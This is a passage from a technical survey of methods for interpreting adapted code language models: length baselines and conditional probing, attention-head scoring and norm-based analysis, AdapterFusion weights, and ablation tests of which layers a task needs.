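`describe` has 38 tokens and a complexity of 1, while `sign` has 23 tokens and a complexity of 3. A probe that uses only length will wrongly rank `describe` as more complex. The probe may still score well above chance on an ordinary sample of functions. If an adapter then makes length easier to decode, complexity will seem easier to decode too.

The simplest remedy is to train a classifier on length alone and compare its score with the probe's. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) did this for a different property, whether the code a model is about to write will pass its tests. The probe read the last prompt token of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a decoder without adapters, and reached an AUC of 0.881 on 444 programming tasks. A classifier using only prompt length reached 0.657, and nonlinear classifiers did no better.

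Di Cicco also removed length from the states by fitting a straight line that predicts each of the 2,560 coordinates from prompt length, then subtracting the prediction. The probe's AUC fell only to 0.842, so most of the signal did not depend on a linear effect of length. The method can't remove a nonlinear effect, such as a coordinate that is active only for prompts of medium length. It may also discard real information about correctness that happens to vary with length.

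A baseline can use the prompt's words as well as its length. In *How Much is Left?*, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the length of a model's answer with an average error of 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for always guessing the median. A baseline that used only the prompt's length and words had an error of 50.5, so it achieved half of the probe's improvement over guessing the median.

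Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes reading every probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs can already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict. The normalized score is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The accuracy ceiling for cyclomatic complexity is 100 percent if the model receives the whole function, because the code determines the label. If length alone gave 30 percent accuracy and a probe reached 43 percent, the probe would cover 13 of the 70 points between that baseline and the ceiling, or 19 percent.

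What a probe's accuracy can show depends on the baseline it is compared with. Cyclomatic complexity is little more than a count of `if`, `for` and similar tokens, so a baseline classifier that receives those counts should score close to 100 percent. This leaves a probe almost no room to score higher, so its result can't show that the model computes anything beyond the counts. Complexity is therefore a poor choice for showing that an adapter taught a model how programs are structured. A property that depends on how tokens relate to each other, such as which assignment supplied a variable's value, leaves more room for a probe to beat the baseline.

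Another remedy is to match examples by sorting functions into narrow length bins, taking the same number from each complexity class within a bin, and dropping any bin that lacks a class. A length-only classifier can test whether the bins are narrow enough, since it should then score close to chance. Matching discards data, and the result applies only to the lengths that remain.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reduced the differences in solution length between languages by keeping only samples of 200 to 800 characters. Before this restriction, average solution length ranged from about 280 characters in Python to 1,700 in Rust. The restriction left at least 146 samples per language and lowered the ratio between the longest and shortest averages from about six to 1.61, so some length difference remained.

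### Conditional probing

Conditional probing keeps all the data and compares a probe that receives both a baseline and the hidden state with one that receives only the baseline. If the baseline is the function's length, both probes receive it, so the hidden state can raise the score only by adding information other than length. Length is best supplied as a set of bins, because a linear probe can't learn a curved relation between complexity and length given as a single number.

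Subtracting the baseline's score from the state's score can give a different result from conditional probing. Hewitt and colleagues describe a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when the word itself doesn't determine it. Most words are unambiguous, so a probe on this representation scores worse than a probe on the word, and subtraction gives a negative result. Conditional probing gives a positive one because the representation supplies the information that the word lacks. In ELMo, subtraction gave 0.20 bits of part-of-speech information beyond the embeddings in the first layer and 0.16 in the second. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, so much of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the embeddings already provided.

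To isolate an adapter's contribution, one uses the frozen model's state as the baseline and adds the adapted model's state at the same layer and token. Suppose, in another invented example, that linear probes for complexity have these losses:

| Input to the probe | Loss in bits |
|---|---|
| Frozen state | 0.60 |
| Adapted state | 0.55 |
| Both states | 0.35 |

Adding the adapted state to the frozen one reduces the loss by 0.25 bits, and adding the frozen state to the adapted one reduces it by 0.20 bits. So the adapter made 0.25 bits newly readable and made 0.20 bits that were already readable harder to reach. Comparing the two models separately shows only the net gain of 0.05 bits.

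To test whether the adapter made anything readable beyond length, one compares a baseline probe trained on length and the frozen state with a probe trained on those two plus the adapted state.

A positive conditional gain is evidence that the adapter learned something only if it exceeds the gain from a random adapter of matched size. A random adapter can also produce a positive gain, and the probe on both states has twice as many inputs, which makes overfitting more likely. Replacing the adapted state with the random adapter's state controls for both effects, because the probe still has the same number of inputs.

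### Results that fail on new data

A probe may pass all these checks on one dataset and fail on another. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes on seven models to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. The essays came from nine collections in seven languages, and the probes were scored by their agreement with human ratings (1 is perfect, 0 is chance). With all nine collections in both the training and test data, the average score was 0.587. When each probe was tested on a collection it had not trained on, the average fell to 0.379, and the probes' lead over a baseline of essay, sentence and word length shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Linear and nonlinear probes both failed to generalize, apparently because they relied on differences between the collections, such as topic and language.

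Programming projects also have their own topics and naming habits. An adapter might make these easier for a probe to detect, and the probe could use them to predict complexity if some projects contain more complicated functions than others. Testing the probe on projects excluded from its training data checks for this, and testing it on an excluded programming language is a harder test.

A probe may fail on new data even if it didn't learn a shortcut. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) examines probes that predict whether a language model's answer is correct. The probes transferred poorly to other tasks, but probes trained and tested on the same dataset could still do well. The hidden states still contained the information but encoded it differently, as in Duan's tests of probes reused after LoRA training.

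A probe may also score lower on new data because the data contain less information about the probed quantity. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of simulated studies and probed them for a quantity that the calculation requires. In a new setting, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40. But the maximum that any method could explain from the same input also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the normalized score rose slightly, from 0.78 to 0.82. The gain from conditional probing fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the maximum possible gain fell too. Frozen and adapted models have the same maximum when they process the same functions, but normalization matters when comparing an adapter's gain on Java with its gain on Python.

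Baselines also have sampling error. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, looked for signs that a model had trained on benchmark questions by testing whether a probe separates suspect questions from others better than differences in the text would predict. Braun repeatedly shuffled the labels and retrained the probe to see what results chance could produce. One result seemed significant (p = 0.0075), but the baseline correction varied more across data splits than the chance results did, and including this variation raised the p-value to 0.0745. An adapter study that subtracts a length baseline should likewise re-estimate the baseline on every split and include its variation in the error bars.

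### When a probe finds nothing

A probe near chance is weak evidence that a property is absent. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which a probe for prospective representations stayed near chance on 293 pairs of examples, although the model could do the underlying task. Either the model's states didn't make the information accessible, or the probe couldn't extract information that was there. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) identifies three causes of failure: a weak signal, too few samples, and a geometry that a linear probe can't use.

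In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied hidden states from Qwen 2.5 7B's step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer at once, and recorded which states led to the correct answer. On causal judgement questions, a linear probe could hardly tell these states from the others, with an AUC of 0.52. But when they used the same states to build a separate direction for each question and turned the model's state towards it, the model's accuracy rose from 56 to 86 percent.

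The 86 percent shows that the states differed in a way that affected the answer but that the probe missed. A single linear probe has to use the same direction for every question, whereas the useful directions were specific to each question. Building those directions required knowing the correct answers, so the 86 percent doesn't measure what the model could do unaided.

The same caution applies to fully fine-tuned CodeBERT, whose last layer gave a probe accuracy of only 53.60 percent on invalid types. Before concluding that the property is gone, one can try more training data, a nonlinear probe and other tokens. Running the same probe on a property known to be readable at that layer also helps. If the probe fails on that property too, the problem is probably in the set-up.

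### Predicting the states from the properties

Ordinary probes can't show how much of a hidden state a property accounts for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore use an encoding probe, a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a set of properties instead of predicting a property from the hidden state. They measure the share of variance the regression leaves unexplained, then remove one property, refit the regression and record how much that share grows. Because the other properties stay in the regression, the increase measures what the removed property contributes beyond them.

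They applied the method to BERT and to versions of wav2vec2, a speech model. In the basic version of wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5 percent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 percent. The encoding probe reversed that order, showing that speech sounds contributed more to the states than speaker identity did. After the model was trained on speaker identification, an ordinary probe could still recognize speech sounds from the top layers to some extent, but those sounds explained almost none of the variance. In BERT, syntax contributed something beyond the words themselves, but less than the words did.

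In an adapter study, one could predict the hidden states of the frozen and adapted models from code length, token counts and complexity. If removing complexity increased the unexplained variance only in the adapted model, the adapter would have made the states vary with complexity in a way that length and token counts don't explain. Complexity would need a definition that the token counts don't determine, or its contribution would be zero by construction.

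Shen and colleagues caution that the result depends on which properties the regression includes and how many numbers represent each one. The method is also correlational, so the share of variance a property explains, large or small, does not show whether that property affects the model's output.

### The smallest set of controls

Suppose a study claims that an adapter made a property more readable at layer 8. Four controls are the minimum.

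| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| The same probe on the frozen model, the adapted model and a model with a random adapter, tested on held-out projects | Any change of similar size would have helped the probe, or the probe recognized the project |
| The gain from adding the adapted state to a baseline of the frozen state and simple features such as length | The adapter only made a correlate easier to read |
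| Random labels for each token string, or labels shuffled within length bins for whole functions | The probe memorized labels or relied on length |
| Several adapter seeds and a second dataset | The gain came from one training run or one collection of code |

The claim is well supported if, on both datasets, the trained adapter's conditional gain exceeds the random adapter's by more than the variation between seeds.

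## How to compare attention with and without adapters

Comparing attention weights with and without an adapter may show whether the adapter changed how information moves between tokens. Saberi and colleagues made this comparison for RoBERTa, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT by looking at pictures of single heads. But a claim about adapters in general requires scoring every head over many functions and measuring how much information each head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

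### Pictures of four heads

Saberi and colleagues used BertViz, a tool that draws lines from a token to the tokens it attends to. They followed the attention of the function name in one Go function and one Ruby function, both named `sum`. The adapters were probably the task adapters for summarization, because they trained language adapters only for C/C++, Java and Python.

| Head | Code | Attention of `sum` without adapters | Attention of `sum` with adapters |
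|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, layer 12, head 3 | Go | Itself and its neighbors | Also `func` and words such as "method" and "prints" |
| RoBERTa, layer 10, head 4 | Ruby | Weak attention to the code | Strong attention to `def` and `end` |
| CodeBERT, layer 11, head 2 | Ruby | Weak attention to related tokens | `def`, `puts`, `+` and words in the comment |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 10, head 7 | Ruby | Several tokens in code and comment | The same tokens, more strongly |

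They take the attention to `func` as a sign that adapted RoBERTa links the function name to that keyword, and the attention to `def` and `end` as a sign that it can detect where the function begins and ends. They conclude more generally that adapters magnify the model's internal embeddings in a way that helps the task.

A simpler explanation is that the head may have shifted toward the previous token, which would produce the same lines because the keywords `func` and `def` come immediately before the function name. The link to "sum" in the comment could arise because the word is the same string as the name. In GraphCodeBERT, the extra attention must have shifted away from other tokens, possibly the special tokens at the start and end of the input, which often receive a large share.

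The choice of heads is also a problem. Each model has 144 heads, and each of the four pictures shows a different one. If 5 percent of heads changed in an interesting-looking way by chance, each model would have about seven to choose from. Saberi and colleagues give no score over a larger set of functions and don't test whether the task depends on these heads, so the pictures show only that adapters changed four heads on two inputs.

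### A score for every head

A measurable version starts with a definition of the relation that the head is supposed to follow. Take this function:

```python
def total(prices, tax):
    cost = sum(prices)
    cost = cost + tax
    print(cost)
    return cost
```

One possible relation is syntactic. Two tokens are siblings if they have the same parent in the syntax tree, as `return` and `cost` do in the last line. Another relation is data flow, which links the last `cost` to the source of its value, the `cost` on the left of the third line.

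Wan, Sui and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, scored every head of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT for attention between siblings. If α_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j, and θ is a threshold, the alignment score is

alignment = (sibling pairs with α_ij > θ) / (all pairs with α_ij > θ)

Wan and colleagues set the threshold θ to 0.3 and used 5,000 functions, leaving out special tokens and any head with fewer than 100 weights above θ. The best head in CodeBERT was head 1 of layer 11, with 67.25 percent of its weights above θ between siblings, and the best in GraphCodeBERT was head 9 of layer 12, with 59 percent. They concluded that attention aligns strongly with syntax, especially in the deeper layers.

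A head can also score well by attending to a fixed position, without responding to the code at all. To detect this, they measured how much a head's map varies between functions:

variability = Σ |α_ij(c) − ᾱ_ij| / (2 · Σ α_ij(c))

The sums run over functions c and positions i and j, and ᾱ_ij is the average weight between those two positions. A head that always attends to the next token has the same map for every function, so its variability is zero. The calculation uses only the first ten tokens of each function, so that every pair of positions has enough data. CodeBERT's best-aligned head depended on content, while head 3 of layer 2 mostly attended to the next token.

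Both scores would help interpret the attention pictures of `sum`. If a head attends more to `def` with the adapter but has low variability, its attention probably depends on position.

### How the threshold changes the result

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, repeated this kind of analysis on 3,000 Python functions and found that the threshold of 0.3 excludes more than 99.5 percent of attention values. The alignment score measures precision, the share of a head's large weights that join siblings. They also measured recall, the share of all sibling pairs that receive a large weight, and found that it was very low. Most heads had their best F-score, which combines precision and recall, at a threshold of 0.05.

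With this threshold and the best F-score in each layer, the conclusion about depth reversed for encoder-only models such as CodeBERT, whose deeper layers captured a smaller share of code relations than their earlier layers. Across all models, attention captured about 30 to 40 percent of syntactic relations and about half of data-flow relations. Most of the missing relations linked a keyword or symbol to an identifier. In `if ignore is None`, for example, one CodeBERT head attended from `if` to `is` but not to `ignore`.

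Some of the loss at a threshold of 0.3 occurs because a token's attention weights sum to one, so at most three can exceed 0.3. In a function of 200 tokens, that is at most 1.5 percent of all weights, even if every head attends to exactly the right tokens. If a token has ten siblings, at most three can count, so its recall cannot exceed 30 percent. At a threshold of 0.05, up to 19 weights per token can count.

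Anand and colleagues also object that the heads with the highest precision often attend only to the next token, which is nearly always a sibling under their definition. This objection may not apply to the original scores, because Wan and colleagues say in a footnote that they exclude tokens that are adjacent in the text. With that exclusion, a next-token head would score close to zero. So two studies of "syntactic attention" can disagree because they treat neighboring tokens differently.

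For adapters, any fixed threshold has a further drawback. If an adapter raises a weight from 0.29 to 0.31, the pair goes from not counting to counting fully, while a rise from 0.35 to 0.90 changes nothing. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, avoid this by averaging the total weight that a variable gives to its definitions:

S = average over uses u of Σ α_uv, summed over the definitions v of u

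This score was computed for every head of two decoders, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on Python and JavaScript. A few heads in each model had high scores and most had low ones, so an average over all heads could hide a large change in the few that follow variables.

A model can also perform better without its attention aligning more closely with code structure. Anand and colleagues found that fine-tuned models captured no more code relations than pre-trained ones, although they do better on their tasks. An adapter may likewise improve summarization without making any attention head follow syntax more closely.

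### Distance, common tokens and the choice of heads

Tokens tend to attend to their neighbors, and related tokens tend to be close together. Some common tokens, such as `(` and `=`, may also attract attention whatever their role. To correct for both effects, one can compare each related pair with unrelated pairs that have the same distance, direction and target token.

For data flow, the comparison should include other occurrences of the same name. The last `cost` in `total` has four earlier copies, only one of which is its source. A head that attends equally to every earlier copy is matching strings, and a head that favors the nearest copy will attend most to the one in `print(cost)`. Neither head is tracking data flow, but both would give the source some attention.

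The next table shows invented numbers for the average weight that one head gives to related pairs and to matched unrelated pairs.

| | Related pairs | Matched unrelated pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| With adapter | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Attention to related tokens rose by 0.08, but attention to unrelated tokens rose by 0.07, so only 0.01 of the increase is specific to the relation. The ratio between the two weights fell from 1.67 to 1.38, which means the head became less selective in relative terms. This could happen if the adapter moved attention from special tokens to code tokens in general. A study should therefore report the share of attention on special tokens alongside the difference and the ratio.

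Scores also need a baseline. *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (2026) uses short programs to imitate the attention patterns of individual heads, and compares how well they fit with how well three simple patterns do. The first pattern puts all of each token's attention on a random token, the second puts every token's attention on the same token, and the third spreads attention evenly. In a decoder, the even pattern covers only the current and earlier tokens, so tokens near the start give each of them a larger share than tokens near the end do. The programs fitted decoder heads better than BERT's, so an adapted encoder's heads may not follow a simple rule.

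The heads to report need to be chosen and scored on different data. Suppose an adapter changed nothing, and each head's apparent change had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The largest of 144 apparent changes would typically be about 0.026, which looks like a clear effect. Choosing heads on one half of the functions and reporting their scores on the other half avoids this problem, as long as each project is entirely in one half. A head that stood out only by chance will then show no change on average.

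Bottleneck adapters leave each head's query and key matrices frozen, so it makes sense to compare the same head across the two models. These adapters can't change first-layer attention, so it should be identical in both models, which provides a check on the calculation. As with probes, a random adapter of matched size shows how far the scores in later layers move under an arbitrary disturbance.

### Weights and the vectors they multiply

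An attention weight is only half of what a head passes on. The contribution of token j to the head's output for token i is

α_ij · f(x_j)

where x_j is the state of token j and f applies the head's value matrix and its part of the output matrix. Suppose a head gives one token a weight of 0.6, but that token's transformed vector has a length of only 0.1. The contribution has length 0.06. Another token has a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 2, so its contribution has length 0.2. The second token contributes more than three times as much with one sixth of the weight. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed measuring this length, ‖αf(x)‖, under the name norm-based analysis.

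*Naturalness of Attention* (Saad and Sharma, 2023) applied the idea to CodeBERT, using 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python functions. The start token had the highest average attention in layers 2 to 4, and attention to the end token peaked between layers 5 and 7. Measured by norm, both tokens contributed less than identifiers did. The likely reason is that a head's weights must sum to one even when no token is relevant, so the surplus goes to tokens with short vectors. If an adapter moves attention away from these tokens, the attention map changes a lot, but losing their small contributions hardly changes the head's output.

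They then computed the syntactic alignment score from the norms as well as the weights. The table gives the best head's percentage score on Python in several layers.

| Layer | Weights | Norms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8 | 83.4 |
| 3 | 34.0 | 27.9 |
| 4 | 38.8 | 76.7 |
| 5 | 34.7 | 63.9 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 26.1 |
| 12 | 37.4 | 48.1 |

Norms aligned better than weights in most layers, with the largest advantage in the early ones. Saad and Sharma give two conflicting pairs of scores for layer 10. Norms are higher in one pair (59.5 to 57), and weights are higher in the other (67.8 to 66.6). The second pair may belong to layer 11, where Wan and colleagues found a similar score of 67.25 for the weights.

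Saad and Sharma rescaled the norms to lie between 0 and 1, and a threshold of 0.3 on that scale may not select as many pairs as the same threshold on weights. This weakens the comparison, because a measure that selects fewer pairs can have higher precision just by keeping only the most extreme ones. Taking the same number of top pairs for both measures would avoid this problem.

Norms matter even more with LoRA. A bottleneck adapter leaves the matrices in f frozen, so f(x_j) changes only when x_j does, whereas LoRA on the value matrices changes f itself. If LoRA modifies nothing else, the first layer's attention maps stay the same while its heads' outputs change, so comparing only the maps would miss the change.

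The norm of a contribution also doesn't show how it affects the output, because two large contributions in opposite directions cancel, and later layers may ignore the direction in which a large contribution lies. *Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models in Syntactic Code Completion* (2025) describes a head that promotes two closing parentheses even when the code needs three or four. Neither its attention weights nor the norms of its contributions would show that it makes the answer worse.

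### The dispute over attention as explanation

Natural-language researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based importance scores, which measure how sensitive the prediction is to each input. They also found that very different sets of attention weights could give equivalent predictions.

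This second result is easy to reproduce in a small case. If two tokens have the same transformed vector, any division of attention between them produces the same output. For example, a head could move all its weight from one copy of a variable to another without changing the prediction, if both copies hold the same information.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that whether attention counts as explanation depends on how one defines explanation, and that a test has to consider the whole model. They proposed four tests for recurrent networks: replacing the learned weights with uniform ones, measuring how much the weights vary between random seeds, reusing frozen weights from a trained model in a diagnostic, and training a complete model to have different attention but similar predictions. Even where they found reliable alternative weights, these did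 poorly on the diagnostic, so the learned weights contained something useful that the alternatives lacked.

The two results are compatible. Jain and Wallace showed that a large weight isn't reliable evidence that a token was important to the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned weights aren't meaningless just because alternative weights exist. Neither result supports treating an attention line from `sum` to `end` as evidence that the model encodes where a function ends.

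*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes the practical objection that anyone who wants to find the most important input tokens can use saliency methods, which were designed for that purpose. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considers the debate unlikely to end soon. It also notes that changing attention weights without retraining the model can bias a test, because the rest of the network was not trained with the altered weights.

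This dispute affects the claim that a change in a head's attention explains why an adapter produces better summaries. Much of it doesn't affect the narrower question of whether the adapter changed the head's attention, which can be measured. Two of Wiegreffe and Pinter's tests are easy to apply to adapters. One is to train several adapters with different seeds and check whether they change the same heads. The other is to give a head uniform attention and see whether the task score falls.

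### Attention in recent decoder models

Recent studies of code models more often combine attention scores with interventions. Zhao and Du had models fill in a missing variable name, first with the eight heads with the highest variable-to-definition scores masked, then with eight random heads masked for comparison. They also fine-tuned the models in several ways, including LoRA with an extra loss that pushed those eight high-scoring heads to attend to the definition.

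| Model and language | Original | 8 top heads masked | 8 random heads masked | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharper attention | Attention to definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 0.335 | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.343 | 0.351 | 0.362 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 0.304 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 0.323 | 0.333 | 0.344 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 0.890 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.903 | 0.909 |
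| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.862 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.884 |

Masking the top heads always lowered performance more than masking random ones, so the attention score identified heads that matter. But one random set is a weak control. On Python, masking it lowered Llama's performance by 0.040, more than half of the 0.070 drop from masking the top heads.

Training with the extra loss gained more than twice as much as ordinary fine-tuning. Zhao and Du attribute this to a stronger link between a variable and its definition. The "sharper attention" method helps test this explanation because it encouraged heads to concentrate their attention without specifying where. It achieved 59 to 83 percent of the gain. Much of the benefit may therefore not require attention to the definition in particular.

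*Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) used a stricter control in a study of three code models that write either a real solution or a placeholder comment, partly by copying what a neighboring function in the prompt does. Cutting the 16 heads that attended most to that function removed 28 to 58 percent of the copying effect. Cutting each of three random sets of 16 heads from the same layers removed at most 4 percent.

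The same study also shows that choosing heads by a familiar attention pattern can miss influential ones. In each model, only one or two of the 12 heads with the largest individual effects passed a standard test for induction. Induction heads had been obvious candidates for copying because they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to what followed it.

*Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives another reason to score heads separately. The experiments compared attention to code and to instructions in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on original code, obfuscated code, and obfuscated code with steered attention. Steering concentrated strong attention to code in a smaller group of late-layer heads rather than increasing it in all of them, and other heads remained sensitive to the instructions. Steering is not an adapter, but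 an adapter could produce a similar pattern, which averaging over the heads in each layer would hide.

### The weights that AdapterFusion gives to whole adapters

AdapterFusion, which blends the outputs of several adapters, produces another set of attention weights. These divide attention between adapters instead of between tokens. For each token in each layer, the feed-forward block's output h supplies the query, and each adapter's output z_n supplies a key and a value, through learned matrices Q, K and V:

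s_n = softmax over n of (hQ · z_nK)

output = Σ s_n · z_nV

If a token has a weight of 0.8 on the Ruby adapter, that adapter's output makes up 80 percent of the mixture for the token. The weight does not measure whether the token attends to `def` or `end`.

*AdvFusion* (Saberi, Fard and colleagues, 2023) trained AdapterFusion on CodeBERT with adapters for six languages and measured the attention weights that mix the adapters' outputs on Ruby summarization. In most layers, more than 80 percent of the attention went to the Ruby adapter. The researchers concluded that the model learned little from the other languages. To change this, they designed the AdvFusion method, which first trains the mixing weights with the target language's adapter set to zero, then restores that adapter and continues training.

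Afterward, the Go adapter received 52.9 percent of the attention in layer 2, and the Python adapter received 56.2 percent in layer 4. The BLEU score rose from 15.38 to 16.53 for Ruby summaries but fell slightly, from 18.40 to 18.28, for Python summaries.

The percentages may exaggerate the preference for one language because Saberi and colleagues calculated them after min-max normalization, which sets the smallest value to 0 and the largest to 1. Suppose the Ruby adapter has an average weight of 0.20 and the other five have 0.16 each. If the normalization runs across the languages within a layer, Ruby becomes 1 and the others become 0, so Ruby appears to receive 100 percent of the attention. Using raw weights would avoid this exaggeration.

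The adapters' outputs also have a large part in common. Each one is z_n = a_n + r, where a_n is the adapter's own write and r is the feed-forward output that all the adapters share. Because the weights sum to one, the mixture is

Σ s_n · z_nV = rV + Σ s_n · a_nV

The shared part passes through unchanged however the model divides its attention among the adapters. If the adapters' writes are short compared with r, or similar to one another, a large shift in attention from the Ruby adapter to the Go adapter may make little difference. The comparison should therefore use the length of s_n · a_nV for each adapter, the counterpart of the norm-based measure for tokens.

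Esmaeili and colleagues repeated the analysis on decoders, with adapters trained on the task in each language. When Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B generated PHP, AdapterFusion again gave the PHP adapter more than 80 percent of the attention in most layers. AdvFusion gave the C and Go adapters more attention in some higher layers. It also raised the BLEU score from 10.99 to 14.63, but a single task adapter with no mixing reached 24.32.

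On translation into Julia, the pattern reversed. AdvFusion concentrated on the Julia adapter in the upper layers, while AdapterFusion spread its attention more evenly. This comparison used only 18 examples. With Compacter modules in place of bottleneck adapters, the two methods had similar attention patterns, yet 36.0 percent of AdvFusion's translations passed their tests on the first attempt, compared with 24.3 percent for AdapterFusion. Esmaeili and colleagues conclude that how a method divides its attention doesn't by itself determine performance.

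## How to test which layers and directions the task needs

Suppose an adapted code model flags functions that open a file and never close it, and a probe on its layer-8 states can predict whether a function closes its file. The model may still be using something else, such as how often the word `open` occurs. To show that the task needs the information the probe reads, one has to remove that information from the states and check whether performance drops more than it does after a random removal of the same size.

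### Properties that models encode without needing them

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. From a large dataset, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. They trained other copies of the models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both sets of models for tense.

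The models were simpler than transformers. One added up the vectors of the words in a sentence, and the others were recurrent networks. For the model that added up word vectors, the probe for tense reached 82.2 percent accuracy when tense had been useless in training and 82.4 percent when it had been useful. Chance was 50 percent.

Most of this information came from the models' initial pre-trained word vectors. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to about 61 percent, again regardless of whether tense had varied in training. Similarly, most of what a frozen code model computes about a program stays in the hidden states after an adapter is added, whether or not the new task needs it.

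A model can encode information its task doesn't need even without pre-training. Ravichander and colleagues used a synthetic task in which a network classified whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random place in half the strings, and a probe could then detect the c well above chance. Networks with fewer hidden units solved the task equally well, but the probe detected the c less accurately in them, so smaller models may encode less unneeded information.

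### Better answers with the same probe results

Conversely, an adapter can improve a model's answers without changing what a probe can read. In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) found this in Qwen3-VL 8B, which takes images and text. They showed the model diagrams of five nodes joined by arrows and asked which way the arrow between nodes A and B pointed. It was right 53.9 percent of the time, close to chance, although linear probes could read the direction from its hidden states.

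They then trained LoRA modules of rank 4 on 4,900 diagrams. One version modified only the language model, and another also modified the vision encoder, which processes the image first. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Chance | Before training | LoRA in language model | LoRA in both parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of an arrow | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Number of arrows into a node | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
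| Number of arrows out of a node | 20.0 | 40.6 | 66.0 | 68.3 |
| Whether a two-step path exists | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

The layer curves stayed largely the same, as did the positions from which the probes could read each property, so anyone who had only probed this model would have concluded that LoRA did very little. Yoshida and colleagues infer that LoRA mainly trained the model to use signals it already had. They add that the changes may be in nonlinear steps or late decoding, which linear probes would miss, and that rank 4 may be too low to alter the overall structure of the states. They present the comparison as plots without a table of differences, so changes of a few points could be hard to see.

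They also tested which hidden states the answers depend on in the model without LoRA. At every image position where a probe beat chance, they replaced the hidden state with an average state. They then compared the drop in performance with the drop from replacing the same number of random positions. For the shape of a node, replacing the chosen positions lowered performance by 52.0 points more than replacing random ones at the input to the language model, by 10.4 points more at layer 18, and by no more at layer 35. The probes' accuracy hardly changed over those layers. By layer 35, the model had presumably already moved the information it needed into the text positions.

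The random control failed for one property, the number of arrows. Probes could read it from every image position in most layers, so the "random" positions were the same as the chosen ones and the difference was necessarily zero. When Yoshida and colleagues replaced only the better half of the positions, the extra damage was 14.9 to 21.7 points at every tested layer except the last.

### What the remaining layers can decode

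A probe is an outside reader, and the layers above a hidden state may not be able to read what it reads. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, compared the two on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a decoder without adapters. Their prompts contained a short program whose answer is a single digit, for example:

```python
x = 2
for i in range(3):
    x = x + 1
```

Chen and colleagues used a linear probe at every layer to predict the answer (here 5) from the state of the prompt's last token. To test whether the model's own layers could also get the answer from that state, they saved it and ran a second prompt that contained the question but not the program. They replaced the last token's state at the same layer with the saved one and let the remaining layers finish. They then subtracted the logits (the scores the model gives each possible next token) for the question alone from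 the resulting logits, and checked whether the correct digit ranked first.

In a 28-layer model, when both methods succeeded at some layer, the probe did so an average of 10.7 layers earlier. Across 16 models, the gap ranged from 24 to 42 percent of model depth. A method that guesses among ten digits will sometimes be right by luck at an early layer, so Chen and colleagues also tried requiring correct answers at two or three layers in a row, and the main findings held.

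The gap probably overstates how long the model leaves the answer unused. In the normal run, the later layers can still attend to the program, but in the second run they have only the one saved state. A state that fails this test may be a half-finished result that the model would have completed by attending to the program again.

The comparison is useful because the two measures can change separately. As the programs' function calls went from one level deep to three, the answer became readable at about the same layer. But the share of programs for which the remaining layers could decode it fell from about 79 to 40 percent, and the share that ended in a correct answer after passing that test fell from 61.1 to 2.5 percent. An adapter could do the reverse and make the answer usable several layers earlier without changing the probe's curve. Running both tests on Yoshida and colleagues' model would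 show whether LoRA did this.

### Zeroing adapters layer by layer

The most direct test of an adapter is to switch it off. With a bottleneck adapter, one multiplies its write by a switch m:

h + m · U · ReLU(D · h)

The procedure is to score the full model on held-out examples, set m to 0 in one layer, score it again, and repeat for every layer. For LoRA, one leaves out B·A·x instead.

A drop in the score after removing an adapter may only mean that the model is sensitive to any disturbance at that layer. A control for this is to leave the adapter on and add a random vector with the same norm as the adapter's output. If this lowers the score as much as removing the adapter does, the drop isn't evidence that the model needed the adapter's particular contribution. For a group of adapters, the control is to remove random groups of the same size.

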